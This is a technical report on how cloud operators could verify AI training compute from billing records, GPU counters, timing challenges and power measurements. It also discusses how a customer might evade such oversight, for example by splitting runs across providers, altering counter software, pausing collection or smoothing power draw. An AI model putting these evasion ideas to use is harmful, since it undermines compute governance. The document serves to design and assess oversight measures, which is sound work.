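|---|---|---|---|
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 60 | 34% | 57,000 |
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 60 | 40% | 49,000 |
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 90 | 34% | 38,000 |
| 989 trillion (16-bit) | 90 | 40% | 33,000 |
| 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 90 | 34% | 19,000 |

The differences matter if a regulator turns one of these numbers into a rule. If providers had to report only customers with 60,000 H100s, a customer with 40,000 could train past the threshold in 90 days without being reported. A rule that counts GPU-hours doesn't need to assume a duration, but it still depends on the assumed utilization. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. Heim and Egan recommend warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, but a customer running at 50 percent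 utilization would already have reached the full 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when its GPU-hours triggered the 80 percent warning. Published estimates should include the peak, number format, duration and utilization used.

A customer could weaken the count further by training a model partway on one cloud and continuing on another, which would keep each provider's bill below the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also estimate the rate of computation, because a customer that trains in stages still needs a very large cluster at each stage. The rate wouldn't identify a customer that trains slowly on a smaller cluster, but the example customer would need almost four years at 40 percent utilization, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

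### Very different months, same bill

The example customer's 184,320 instance-hours could represent one training run on all 2,048 GPUs, or 64 experiments that each used four instances for the whole month. At 40 percent utilization, each experiment could train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 1.8 trillion tokens. The customer could instead have run a finished 70-billion-parameter model for its users, which requires only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter for each token. At 10 percent utilization, it could process about 3.75 trillion tokens. The instances could also have been idle all month. If the customer kept all 256 instances running for the month, its GPU charges would be the same in every case.

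A customer's choice of hardware can suggest whether it is training a model or running inference. Heim and Egan point out that large-scale training needs fast connections among many chips, whereas an inference service can spread copies of a model over several data centers and needs fast connections only within small groups of chips. By this reasoning, 256 tightly connected nodes suggest training. This evidence is weaker if the provider sells its best GPUs only in tightly connected clusters, because inference customers then get the fast network even if they don't need it.

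Changes in the number of instances can reveal more. A customer that rents on demand and runs 150 instances every afternoon but 60 every night is probably serving users. This pattern is less likely to appear when the customer reserves instances, since it has little reason to shut down instances it has already paid for.

An inference service has to send its answers out, but the amount of data transferred doesn't reliably distinguish inference from training, because text takes up little space. If all 3.75 trillion tokens were output, at about four bytes each, they would come to 15 TB. A customer that trained a 70-billion-parameter model and copied out about a hundred saved versions of it would transfer roughly as much. The timing of the transfers may help more, since answers to users should follow a daily rhythm. But AWS notes that the data-transfer rows in its bills don't include a resource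 identifier, so an operator working only from the bill couldn't tell whether the traffic came from the GPU instances or from the customer's website.

Some bills identify the work more directly. In SageMaker, a managed AI service, AWS marks charges for a deployed model as "Hosting", which means inference. On Google Kubernetes Engine, a customer that turns on cost allocation gets billing labels with each workload's name and type. The type might be a Job, which runs until it finishes, or a Deployment, which normally stays up to answer requests. Training is usually a Job, but so is running a model once over a million stored documents. A name like `pretrain-70b` could identify the workload as training, but the customer can choose any name.

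## What do GPU counters measure?

The example customer's bill can't show whether its 2,048 GPUs did any work. GPU counters can, if the operator has access to them. Some counters also give a fair measure of how much arithmetic the chips performed, but the best-known one, GPU utilization, is a poor guide to that.

### The parts of the chip

An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the processing blocks that do its calculations. Each SM contains general-purpose cores and also tensor cores, which can only multiply matrices but do it much faster. In one clock cycle, an SM can perform 4,096 FLOP on its tensor cores at 16-bit precision, against 256 on its general-purpose cores at 32-bit, according to Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. The tensor cores run at up to 1,830 million cycles per second, so the peak for the whole chip is:

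132 × 4,096 × 1,830 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second

The peak rate in the earlier compute estimates is that of the tensor cores, the GPU units that perform matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in today's large AI models, so an operator that could read only one counter would learn the most from tensor-core activity.

A model's weights sit in high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. An H100 has 80 GB of this memory and can move about 3.35 TB per second between it and the SMs. NVLink carries data between the GPUs in a node at up to 900 GB per second. PCIe, which is about a seventh as fast, links each GPU to the server's main processor and often to its network cards.

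Programs send work to a GPU as kernels, short functions that thousands of threads execute at once, in groups of 32 called warps. A kernel often finishes in microseconds and seldom takes more than a few milliseconds, so even at the highest routine sampling rate, each reading is an average over many kernels.

### NVML's basic readings

| Reading | What it measures | What a high value suggests | What a low value suggests |
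|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Percent of the sample period in which at least one kernel was running | The GPU rarely waited for work | The GPU often had nothing to do |
| Memory utilization | Percent of the period in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory | Frequent memory traffic | Little traffic, however full the memory is |
| Memory used | Memory that running programs have allocated | A large model, or software that reserves memory in advance | A small job, or no job |
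| Power | Watts drawn by the GPU | Heavy work | Light work or idleness |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius | Heavy work or poor cooling | Light work or good cooling |
| SM clock | Millions of cycles per second | No power or heat limit in force | Idleness, or a limit in force |
| PCIe throughput | Data sent and received over the last 20 milliseconds | Loading data, or exchanging it with other nodes | Data mostly staying on the GPU |

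NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines the two utilization readings and gives a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. People easily mistake "memory utilization" for the share of memory in use. If the example customer had loaded a model onto a GPU but no users had arrived, memory used might be 70 GB while memory utilization was zero.

Dell's *PowerEdge* guide to NVIDIA's command-line tool defines the memory-used figure as the memory programs have allocated, which can be more than they need. Common AI software keeps memory allocated after it has finished using it, and inference servers often reserve most of a GPU's memory at startup. Nearly full memory therefore shows that somebody is using the GPU, but the data stored there may take up much less space than the figure reported.

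NVIDIA's driver also records why a GPU has slowed down, which makes clock readings more useful. A GPU that lowers its clock because it has reached its power limit is probably working hard, but one that has cut its clock by half or more because of heat may just have a broken fan. Utilization can also be misleading when a server starts up, because the driver's check of the GPU's memory can produce high readings before the customer has run anything.

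### DCGM's profiling metrics

DCGM reads hardware counters that distinguish between parts of the chip. The definitions and thresholds below are from NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation.

| Metric | What it measures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| SM active | Share of time an SM had at least one warp on it, averaged over all SMs | Effective use requires 0.8 or more, but 0.8 doesn't guarantee it; below 0.5 usually means ineffective use |
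| SM occupancy | Warps present on the SMs, as a share of the maximum | A higher value helps mainly when memory bandwidth is the limit |
| Tensor active | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active | High values mean heavy matrix multiplication; a test program that does nothing else reaches about 0.93 |
| DRAM active | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory | The practical maximum is about 0.8 |
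| NVLink traffic | Bytes per second sent to and received from other GPUs | High values mean the GPUs in a node are exchanging a lot of data |

All of these are averages over an interval, so different behavior can produce the same number. A tensor-active value of 0.2 could come from a fifth of the SMs working at full rate for the whole interval, or from every SM working at full rate for a fifth of it. It could also come from every SM working steadily at a low rate, but SM active would then be near 1, so comparing the two counters helps identify this case.

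An operator no longer needs DCGM to get most of these metrics on recent chips. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that NVML has offered its own versions of SM, tensor-core, PCIe and NVLink activity since the H100's generation. But they found that the new SM readings vary with clock speed. In tests with a range of scientific programs and benchmarks, the uncorrected values differed from a detailed profiler's by an average of 28 percentage points for one metric and 9 for another. Adjusting for clock speed reduced the differences to about 2 points and 1 point. Without this correction, an operator comparing GPUs that run at different speeds may mistake a slow clock for a light workload.

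### Why "GPU utilization" misleads

GPU utilization ignores how much of the chip is busy, so the earlier job that occupied one of an A100's 108 SMs could register as 100 percent. Its SM active reading would be about 0.01, or 1 percent. For *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li monitored 7,399 real jobs on a university cluster, and half averaged less than 5 percent SM activity. Chemists and chemical engineers used most of that cluster's GPU time, so a company training large models would probably see higher SM activity.

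SM active accounts for empty SMs, but it does not measure arithmetic. A warp waiting for data from memory counts as active, so an SM can appear fully busy while calculating almost nothing.

Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, estimate arithmetic from two readings that most operators with DCGM can collect:

share of peak arithmetic ≈ tensor active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Tensor activity measures the fraction of cycles that did useful matrix work, and the clock term accounts for how many cycles there were. The clock can matter a lot. During one sustained matrix multiplication on an H100, it averaged 1,352 MHz, 74 percent of the tensor cores' maximum clock speed.

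The earlier sample from node-017 showed GPU utilization of 99 percent and tensor activity of 0.44. If the clock averaged 1,600 MHz, the estimate for that GPU is:

0.44 × (1,600 ÷ 1,830) ≈ 0.38

The GPU was performing about 38 percent of its peak arithmetic, or 380 teraFLOP per second. Its MFU could be lower, because MFU counts only the arithmetic required by the model. Developers often save memory by discarding the results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. A training step that repeats the whole forward pass does about four units of work for every three required, so the MFU would be about 29 percent. A utilization of 99 percent and an MFU of 29 percent would then both be correct for the same GPU.

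A reading of 38 percent would be good. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) puts well-optimized training at 35 to 45 percent of what the chip can do, and NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 20 percent over a two-week period.

Tensor activity also gives a better compute estimate than the bill, which required assuming a utilization between 20 and 50 percent. If the example customer's GPUs averaged 38 percent tensor activity all month, they performed about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 16-bit precision. However, the tensor counter measures busy cycles in any number format, and a cycle does twice as much work at 8-bit precision. NVIDIA lists separate counters for integer, half-precision and double-precision tensor work, but none for 8-bit floating point, so the true total could be up to twice as large.

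Pedersen and colleagues compared their estimate with the MFU that developers' own software reported for 608 training jobs on H100s. The correlation was moderate, at 0.53, and the average difference was about 6 percentage points. Errors in the developers' software caused much of the disagreement. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported an MFU of 54 percent because it used the wrong formula for an unusual model design. The corrected MFU was 18 percent, and the estimate from the counters was 26 percent. Removing 82 jobs with errors of this kind raised the correlation to 0.78. For groups of jobs on 768 or more GPUs, the average difference was always below 5 points, which is encouraging for a cluster the size of the example customer's.

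In another case from Pedersen and colleagues, the software reported 26 percent and the counters 34 percent, mostly because the counters included repeated forward passes. The software's figure was correct under the usual definition of MFU, which excludes repeated work because the model doesn't need it, but Pedersen and colleagues treat it as a mistake. An operator that used the counters to check a developer's declared training compute would have to ask whether the declared figure includes repeated work.

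### Arithmetic intensity

Tensor activity is often low even in well-written software, because the tensor cores can calculate much faster than memory can supply them with numbers. Whether this holds a program back depends on its arithmetic intensity:

arithmetic intensity = FLOP performed ÷ bytes moved to or from memory

Dividing an H100's peak arithmetic by its memory bandwidth gives the break-even point:

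989 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

A program below this intensity is memory-bound, meaning the tensor cores spend time waiting for data from memory. A program above it is compute-bound, meaning the tensor cores limit its speed. Engineers call this comparison the roofline model.

For a language model, the intensity depends mainly on how many tokens the GPU processes together. Each weight takes up two bytes at 16-bit precision, and the GPU performs two operations with it per token in the forward pass. A GPU that fetches the weights to process one token therefore does about one FLOP per byte. If it processes 64 tokens with the same fetch, it does about 64. For a matrix of N × N weights and a batch of B tokens, a fuller formula also counts the bytes for the inputs and outputs:

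2BN² ÷ (2N² + 4BN) = BN ÷ (N + 2B)

When N is 8,192, a typical size for a large model, memory stops being the constraint at the break-even point of about 320 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the GPU performs 2,048 FLOP per byte.

Training usually processes thousands of tokens together on each GPU, so it tends to be compute-bound. Reading a user's prompt also tends to be compute-bound, because all the prompt's tokens are available at once. But the model then writes its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. Every step has to fetch the weights again, and each user adds only one token to the batch.

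Suppose the example customer runs a 70-billion-parameter model across the eight GPUs of one node. The weights take up 140 GB, or 17.5 GB per GPU, and each GPU takes at least 5.2 milliseconds to read its share once. The arithmetic for one user's token takes 0.018 milliseconds, so the tensor cores would be active for about 0.3 percent of the time. Generating tokens for 64 users at once would raise this to about 22 percent without taking much longer, which is why inference companies try to batch as many users as they can.

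### The pattern to expect from each kind of work

These calculations suggest a rough pattern for each kind of work, assuming that the GPUs are busy and the software is reasonably efficient.

| Work | GPU utilization | SM active | Tensor active | DRAM active | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-batch training | Near 100% | High | Medium to high | Medium | Heavy, in regular bursts |
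| Reading prompts | Near 100% | High | High | Medium | Heavy if the model spans several GPUs |
| Generating tokens | Near 100% | Medium to high | Low | High | Frequent small exchanges if the model spans several GPUs |
| Model loaded, no users | Near 0% | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

GPU utilization can't distinguish the first three rows from one another. Tensor active and DRAM active together distinguish them much better. The sample from node-017, with tensor activity of 0.44, fits training or prompt reading better than generation.

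This pattern is hard to turn into fixed rules. Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a dashboard that uses thresholds to sort GPUs into 12 categories. The dashboard labels a GPU "memory-bound" if DRAM active is at least 50 percent and SM active is below 50 percent. But waiting warps count as active, so a GPU that is generating tokens could easily have SM active at 85 percent, DRAM active at 70 and tensor active at 5. The dashboard would label it "compute-heavy", although it is limited by memory. The dashboard also puts training and large-scale inference in the same category, the one for the highest tensor activity.

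Some workloads break the pattern more seriously. Reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in training language models, spends much of its time generating answers for a grader to score, and during that time its GPUs look like those running an inference service. Conversely, when a company runs a finished model over millions of stored documents, the work needs only large forward passes and keeps the tensor cores as busy as training does. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 send each token through only a few of their many parts, so each part gets a smaller batch, which lowers the intensity of both training and inference.

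Inefficient software can also hide training. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model trained on 256 H100s whose tensor cores were idle for most of each training step because someone had left a debugging option on. Turning it off increased the estimated share of peak arithmetic throughput to 2.5 times its previous level. Before the fix, an operator looking only at tensor activity might well have doubted that this was a training run.

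Timing helps with some of these cases. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* describes a 16-GPU job, probably AI training, that repeated the same seven-second cycle for 12 hours. The GPUs were idle for one second of each cycle while they waited for one another. Users of a chatbot would be unlikely to produce such a regular rhythm. But the operator has to sample often enough to see it, and a reading every 10 seconds would average out most of a seven-second cycle. The job's network traffic also appeared in the PCIe counters, because the GPUs exchanged data with the network card over PCIe, so an operator without network records could still see signs of a job that spans several nodes.

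The counters are better at distinguishing some kinds of scientific computing from AI work. Many physical simulations use 64-bit numbers, which neural networks almost never need, and DCGM has a separate counter for 64-bit arithmetic. If that counter were high across the example customer's cluster, the operator could be fairly confident that the main work was not training a language model. A low reading is weaker evidence of AI work, because some weather and seismic software uses 32-bit numbers.

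### The cost of collecting the readings

Polling NVML adds almost no overhead, because the driver already keeps the readings. The utilization value refreshes at most a few times per second, so polling it more often is of little use. The newer NVML metrics require two samples more than 100 milliseconds apart, according to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*.

Collecting DCGM's profiling metrics also takes little processing power. They update once per second by default and ten times per second at most. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li collected them at the fastest setting on nodes with four GPUs, which used only 0.9 percent of one processor core. Storage was a bigger burden, at 1.5 GB per node per day. The example customer's nodes have twice as many GPUs, so the same collection across all of them would produce about 23 TB in 30 days. Few operators have a reason to keep that much. Pedersen and colleagues found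 that a reading every 30 seconds was accurate enough to estimate the average amount of arithmetic, though at longer intervals the tensor counter would leave part of the time unmeasured.

The main restriction is that a GPU can't always measure everything at once. NVIDIA gives the example of the T4, an older inference chip, which can measure SM activity, occupancy, tensor activity and 32-bit arithmetic together, but must alternate between these and 64-bit arithmetic. DCGM switches between them automatically and estimates each metric from samples. If an operator requests too many metrics too often, some come back as zero, and an analyst who didn't know this could mistake a busy GPU for an idle one. Reading the counters also requires administrator privileges, which on many rented servers belong to the customer.

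Developers who want to know which kernel is slow use profilers such as NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, which records when each kernel ran, and Nsight Compute, which examines individual kernels. These tools provide far more detail about a program but are unsuitable for routine monitoring. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li ruled out Nsight Systems for their cluster because it slows jobs down. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* says Nsight Compute can collect basic launch and occupancy data without replaying a kernel, which implies that it must run the kernel again for other measurements.

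The profilers also use the same hardware counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's collection while they run. During the pause, DCGM returns blank values for every GPU on the server. An hour of blanks from node-017 could mean that the customer's engineers were tuning their code, or that someone paused collection to avoid leaving a record.

### Measuring a GPU whose counters may be false

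Everything so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. A customer with full control of a server could alter the software that reports them, and an operator that relied on an agent inside that server might not notice. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signs of activity that don't depend on the counters. An outside party sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which should take longer to arrive if the GPU is busy with other work.

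They built four such tests, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the chip:

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What delays the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try random inputs until a hash function gives a small enough result | Competition for general computing power and memory |
| Verifiable delay function | Do a long chain of squarings in strict order | Competition for the general-purpose cores |
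| Matrix puzzle | Solve a similar search problem using large matrix multiplications | Competition for the tensor cores |
| Memory residency | Hash a large block of random data that should be in the GPU's memory | Some of the data having moved elsewhere |

In the proof-of-work test, each attempt succeeds with probability p, so the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average. Individual solving times vary widely by chance, so the challenger averages many rounds and accepts the result only if the mean time is below a limit. The delay function's timing is much more consistent because it doesn't depend on chance and the GPU can't skip steps.

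Monfared and colleagues ran the tests alongside language models on a T4 and an H100. Larger models generally caused longer delays. On the T4, a 7-billion-parameter model slowed the proof of work more than a 1.1-billion-parameter model did. The matrix puzzle on the H100 was sensitive to models that used the tensor cores heavily, which makes it the most relevant of the timing tests for AI work.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The challenger first stores 60 GB of random data on an H100 and later asks for a hash of it at an unpredictable moment. If the customer has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe, which delayed the answer by over 350 milliseconds in the experiment. A 72-billion-parameter model didn't fit beside the data and pushed some of it out, which visibly delayed the answer.

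These experiments show that heavy use of a GPU can be detected from timing, without relying on the GPU's counters. Monfared and colleagues set no detection thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed cases, so it is unknown how often the tests would be wrong. A delay mostly shows that something else was using the same part of the chip. They also tested with models that were answering queries, so it is unclear whether the delays could distinguish training from inference.

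The tests would also burden an ordinary cloud customer. Running the three timing tests continuously uses extra power and slows the customer's own work. The memory test uses almost no power, but it takes up 60 GB, three quarters of an H100's memory. On the example customer's cluster, it would occupy about 123 of the 164 TB the customer pays for, and hardly anyone training a large model would agree to that.

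## What does power draw reveal?

A customer that controls a server's software can alter what the GPU's counters report, but it can't run the GPU without electricity, which the operator can meter from outside the server. Power readings are therefore good evidence of when a cluster was busy and how heavily it was used. A fast enough meter can also show whether thousands of GPUs were running in step, as they do in a large training run, but most routine meters are too slow for this.

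### Where operators measure power

| Where the operator measures | Time between readings | Load in one reading | What can still show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, through its driver | 0.1 seconds or more | One GPU | Single training steps, single prompts |
| GPU, out-of-band | 5 seconds or more | One GPU | Steps longer than about 10 seconds, long pauses |
| Server, through its management controller | 1 to 5 seconds | GPUs, processors, memory and fans | Steps longer than 2 to 10 seconds, long pauses |
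| Row of racks | 2 seconds | Dozens of servers | Steps longer than about 4 seconds, if the servers work in step |
| Rack power unit | 1 minute | One server or one rack | Starts, stops and pauses of a few minutes |
| Utility meter | 15 minutes or 1 hour | A whole site | Daily patterns, long idle periods |

The intervals for GPUs, servers and rows come from *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024). Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) used the one-minute interval at a US national laboratory in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that about 85 percent of US commercial utility meters record every 15 minutes or every hour. The last column follows from the general sampling rule that a meter needs more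 than two readings per cycle to show a cycle.

The fastest readings require the GPU's driver, which the customer usually controls on a virtual machine with passed-through GPUs. Even Patel and colleagues, working at Microsoft, took their GPU readings from inside virtual machines, as a cloud customer would. They describe out-of-band access to the GPU as slow and unreliable.

### Why training power rises and falls

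A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each GPU first runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the data, which keeps the tensor cores busy and brings the chip close to its power limit. The GPUs then combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the model's weights. No GPU can start the next step until this exchange is complete, so the tensor cores are mostly idle and power drops.

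*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) shows these power swings in readings from a large training job on racks of H100 servers. The paper, a collaboration between Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, is valuable because companies rarely publish power data from production. Most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Power draw rises and falls together across all the GPUs in a job, so the swings add up and can make a single data center's load oscillate by tens of megawatts.

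Power draw dips for longer when the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can restart. A failure can also make the whole cluster's power draw drop at once.

Estimates of how far power falls at each step vary. Choukse and colleagues say it can fall close to the idle level. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes the same for the H100, with a fall from 700 watts to about 100, and calculates a swing of 667 watts per GPU once power supply losses are included. On the example customer's 2,048 GPUs, that would be 1.37 megawatts (MW). Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a typical drop of about 30 percent, based on published measurements, which would give the customer a swing of about 0.4 MW. The size of the drop probably depends largely on the software, because a job that communicates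 while it calculates has a shorter and shallower dip.

The length of a step also varies. If the example customer trained a 70-billion-parameter model at 40 percent utilization, on batches of 4 million tokens, each step would take:

6 × 70 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>6</sup> ÷ (2,048 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 2.1 seconds

A meter that reads a row of racks every two seconds would be too slow to track these steps. With batches of 16 million tokens, each step would take about eight seconds, which is long enough that the same meter could track it.

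### How averaging hides the steps

Many meters report the average power since the last reading. For a smooth swing that repeats f times per second, averaging over τ seconds leaves this share of it:

share remaining = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

| Averaging window | 1-second step | 2-second step | 10-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| 1 second | 0% | 64% | 98% |
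| 5 seconds | 0% | 13% | 64% |
| 1 minute | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Real training steps vary in length, so a little of the swing usually remains even where the table gives zero. Other meters record the power at a single instant. Their readings scatter between high and low during training, which shows that the load is uneven but not how often it rises and falls.

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a program could find this rhythm in the power draw of a whole facility. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one in which the main job, either training or inference, accounted for 90 percent of peak power and smaller training jobs shared the rest. The rhythm of a real run changes over time because a hot chip or a congested network can slow the whole job for hours. So their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each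 frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

The program detected at least 96 percent of the training runs, with false alarms on 1 percent of the inference traces. It needed at least two readings per second and an averaging window of half a second or less. When the meter took one reading per second, or averaged over one second, detection fell to about a third. In tests of deliberate concealment, the program still detected most runs within a day, and concealment made training much less efficient in the runs it missed.

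The results are promising, but nobody has checked the simulated inference load against measurements, so the false-alarm rate in a real data center could be quite different. The program also responds to anything that repeats about once a second, which might include a bulk job that runs a model over stored documents. The power controller of a single A100 also produced its own rhythm, at around 0.4 cycles per second.

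### Inference power follows the users

In *POLCA*, an early study of language models' power use, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) measured power every tenth of a second during inference on a server with eight A100s. Power spiked while a model processed a prompt, often above the GPU's rated limit but usually for less than a second. It was lower and steadier while the model generated its answer. Longer prompts raised the peaks, while longer answers mainly extended the lower-power phase.

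Across a cluster, these spikes don't coincide, because users send their prompts at different times. The fluctuation in total power grows in proportion to the number of nodes when they fluctuate in sync, but only with the square root of that number when they fluctuate independently. Suppose the power of each of the example customer's 256 nodes fluctuates by 1 kilowatt (kW). The total would fluctuate by 256 kW in a single training run, but by only about 16 kW, less than 1 percent of a 2 MW load, if each node served its own users.

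Patel and colleagues found this difference in Microsoft's own clusters. Inference clusters left at least 20 percent of their allotted power unused, while training clusters left only about 10 percent. The 2024 version of the paper changed these figures to 21 percent for inference and 3 percent for training. The researchers wanted to fit more servers into existing buildings, and their simulation suggested that an inference cluster could hold 30 percent more. The power figures suggest that a cluster is more likely to be training if it draws nearly all its allotted power. But they come from one company, and a very busy inference service could probably get closer to the limit.

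Over hours, inference load follows user demand. GPUs shift between reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle, and *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal) models a site's power from how these states combine across many GPUs. A service with mostly local users should therefore use more power during the day than at night, and even a meter that reports every 15 minutes can record the difference. The pattern is weaker if users live in many time zones or if the company runs other work during quiet hours.

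### Measurements on an H100 server

In the journal paper *Single-Node Power Demand During AI Training* (2025), Latif and colleagues measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s, like those in the example customer's order, through the power unit in its rack. They trained ResNet, an image classifier, with two batch sizes, then fine-tuned a model that answers questions about pictures, built on the language model Llama2-13b. For comparison, they ran a stress test that keeps the GPUs multiplying matrices, first alone and then with a second test that loaded the main processors. The last column below multiplies the median readings by 256.

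| Work | Average GPU utilization | Median power of one node | Power of 256 such nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 1.86 kW | 0.48 MW |
| ResNet, batches of 512 images | 36% | 4.68 kW | 1.20 MW |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 images | 77% | 6.26 kW | 1.60 MW |
| Llama2-13b | 93% | 7.92 kW | 2.03 MW |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 100% | 7.97 kW | 2.04 MW |
| Stress test, GPUs and processors | 100% | 8.43 kW | 2.16 MW |

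Even the most demanding test drew much less than the server's 10.2 kW rating, so an operator that used the rating to estimate a training run's power would overestimate it by more than a quarter. The measurements cover one server, which doesn't have to wait for others, so they are little help in estimating the power swings of a large job. They are more useful for estimating its average power.

### What a meter would show about the example customer

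At their limit of 700 watts each, the customer's 2,048 GPUs draw 1.43 MW. The limit applies to power averaged over about a second, and a GPU can exceed it for around 50 milliseconds. Processors, memory, fans and power supplies bring the total to about 2 MW for language-model training, judging from measurements by Latif and colleagues. Parshall estimates that cooling adds 30 to 110 percent, so the load on the building's supply would be 2.6 to 4.3 MW.

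With a meter, the operator could tell whether the GPUs had trained a language model all month or sat idle, which the bill did not show. The servers would use about 1,460 megawatt-hours if the GPUs were training and about 340 if they were idle. A single energy total would be enough to tell the difference, so the operator would not need fast readings or software in the customer's system.

The level of power draw is much less informative about the kind of work. Power draw per server differed by 0.05 kW, less than 1 percent, between training Llama2-13b and running the GPU stress test. The earlier sample from node-017 had a server input of 8,120 watts, which falls between the GPU-only test and the combined test. This shows that the server was working hard, but it could have been training a language model, running a stress test or possibly running a demanding simulation.

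The timing of changes in power draw reveals more about the job. Suppose it stops for two minutes to save a checkpoint and the servers fall to their idle power. One-minute readings would show the total dropping from about 2 MW to 0.5 MW and recovering. In a 15-minute average, the same pause would appear as a dip of about 10 percent, which a longer, shallower slowdown could equally produce. If short dips like this recurred every few hours at all 64 of the customer's racks simultaneously, the operator would have good reason to suspect one large training run.

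Separate rack readings also help distinguish one large run from many small ones. If the customer ran 64 four-node experiments, each in its own rack, the total could stay close to 2 MW all month. But the racks would start, pause and stop at different times, and one-minute readings would show this. A fast meter on the whole cluster could also show much smaller swings in power, perhaps an eighth of those in a single run, because the swings from 64 independent jobs would mostly cancel out.

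A power record would give the operator a fairly complete schedule of the customer's month: when the GPUs were busy, when work stopped, and probably whether all the GPUs were doing the same job. It wouldn't show whether the job involved a language model, a weather model or something else with a regular cycle. Training a new model from scratch could also look the same as continuing to train an old one.

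### Smoothing the load

Data centers have started to remove the swings because of their effect on the power grid, not to protect privacy. Large swings at the wrong frequency can cause oscillations in long transmission lines or in the shafts of power-station turbines, so utilities may limit how much and how quickly a data center's load can change. Choukse and colleagues compare several remedies.

One way to keep power draw steady is to run software that performs extra matrix multiplications whenever the GPU's activity falls, which slowed the customer's own job by less than 5 percent. NVIDIA's newer GB200 also has a feature that holds power above a floor of up to 90 percent of the chip's limit. In a simulation based on the recorded training job, this feature raised energy use by 10.5 percent. Energy storage in the rack wastes less energy because it charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges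 while they calculate.

These methods affect different meters. Storage flattens the power the rack draws from the building, but readings taken at the GPUs still show the swings. The software and the GB200 feature flatten the GPU's own power as well. The software should also raise tensor activity, since it uses matrix multiplications as filler. An operator that estimated the customer's compute from that counter would then include the filler.

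Software that smooths power draw is already in use. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that such software completely removed the training pulses on one very large cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar tool that the company tested on real training jobs using its existing machines. A flat power record is thus weak evidence that a customer isn't training. But a cloud provider usually needs the customer's help to install such software, and if they have discussed training pulses, the provider already knows that the customer is using the GPUs for training.

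### Why energy is a poor measure of computation

Every operation uses energy, so it is tempting to convert megawatt-hours into FLOP. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relationship as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

An outside meter measures only total power. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage, how far the data travels, and even the values of the numbers. The overhead from fans and idle parts of the chip also varies.

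In the ResNet measurements, both runs trained the same network from scratch and went through the same images 200 times, so they needed about the same arithmetic. The run with small batches took 26 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours, while the run with large batches took five hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. An operator that converted energy into FLOP at a fixed rate would estimate that the slower run did about four times as much computation.

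Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much extra computation a dishonest machine operator could hide. On A100s, in the worst case, a perfect power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because other formats are faster.) With strong additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 percent, but a cloud provider with only a meter has no such checks. For the example customer, tensor activity would give a much better estimate than power if the provider could trust the counter. Power readings could then be used to catch gross errors, such as a claim that the cluster was idle in a month when it used 1,460 megawatt-hours.

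### What faster probes can detect

Routine meters miss most of the detail in a GPU's power draw. To record it, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski probe around the power cables of a single H200, a GPU closely related to the H100, and took 10 million readings per second. The probe is a coil that senses changes in the current.

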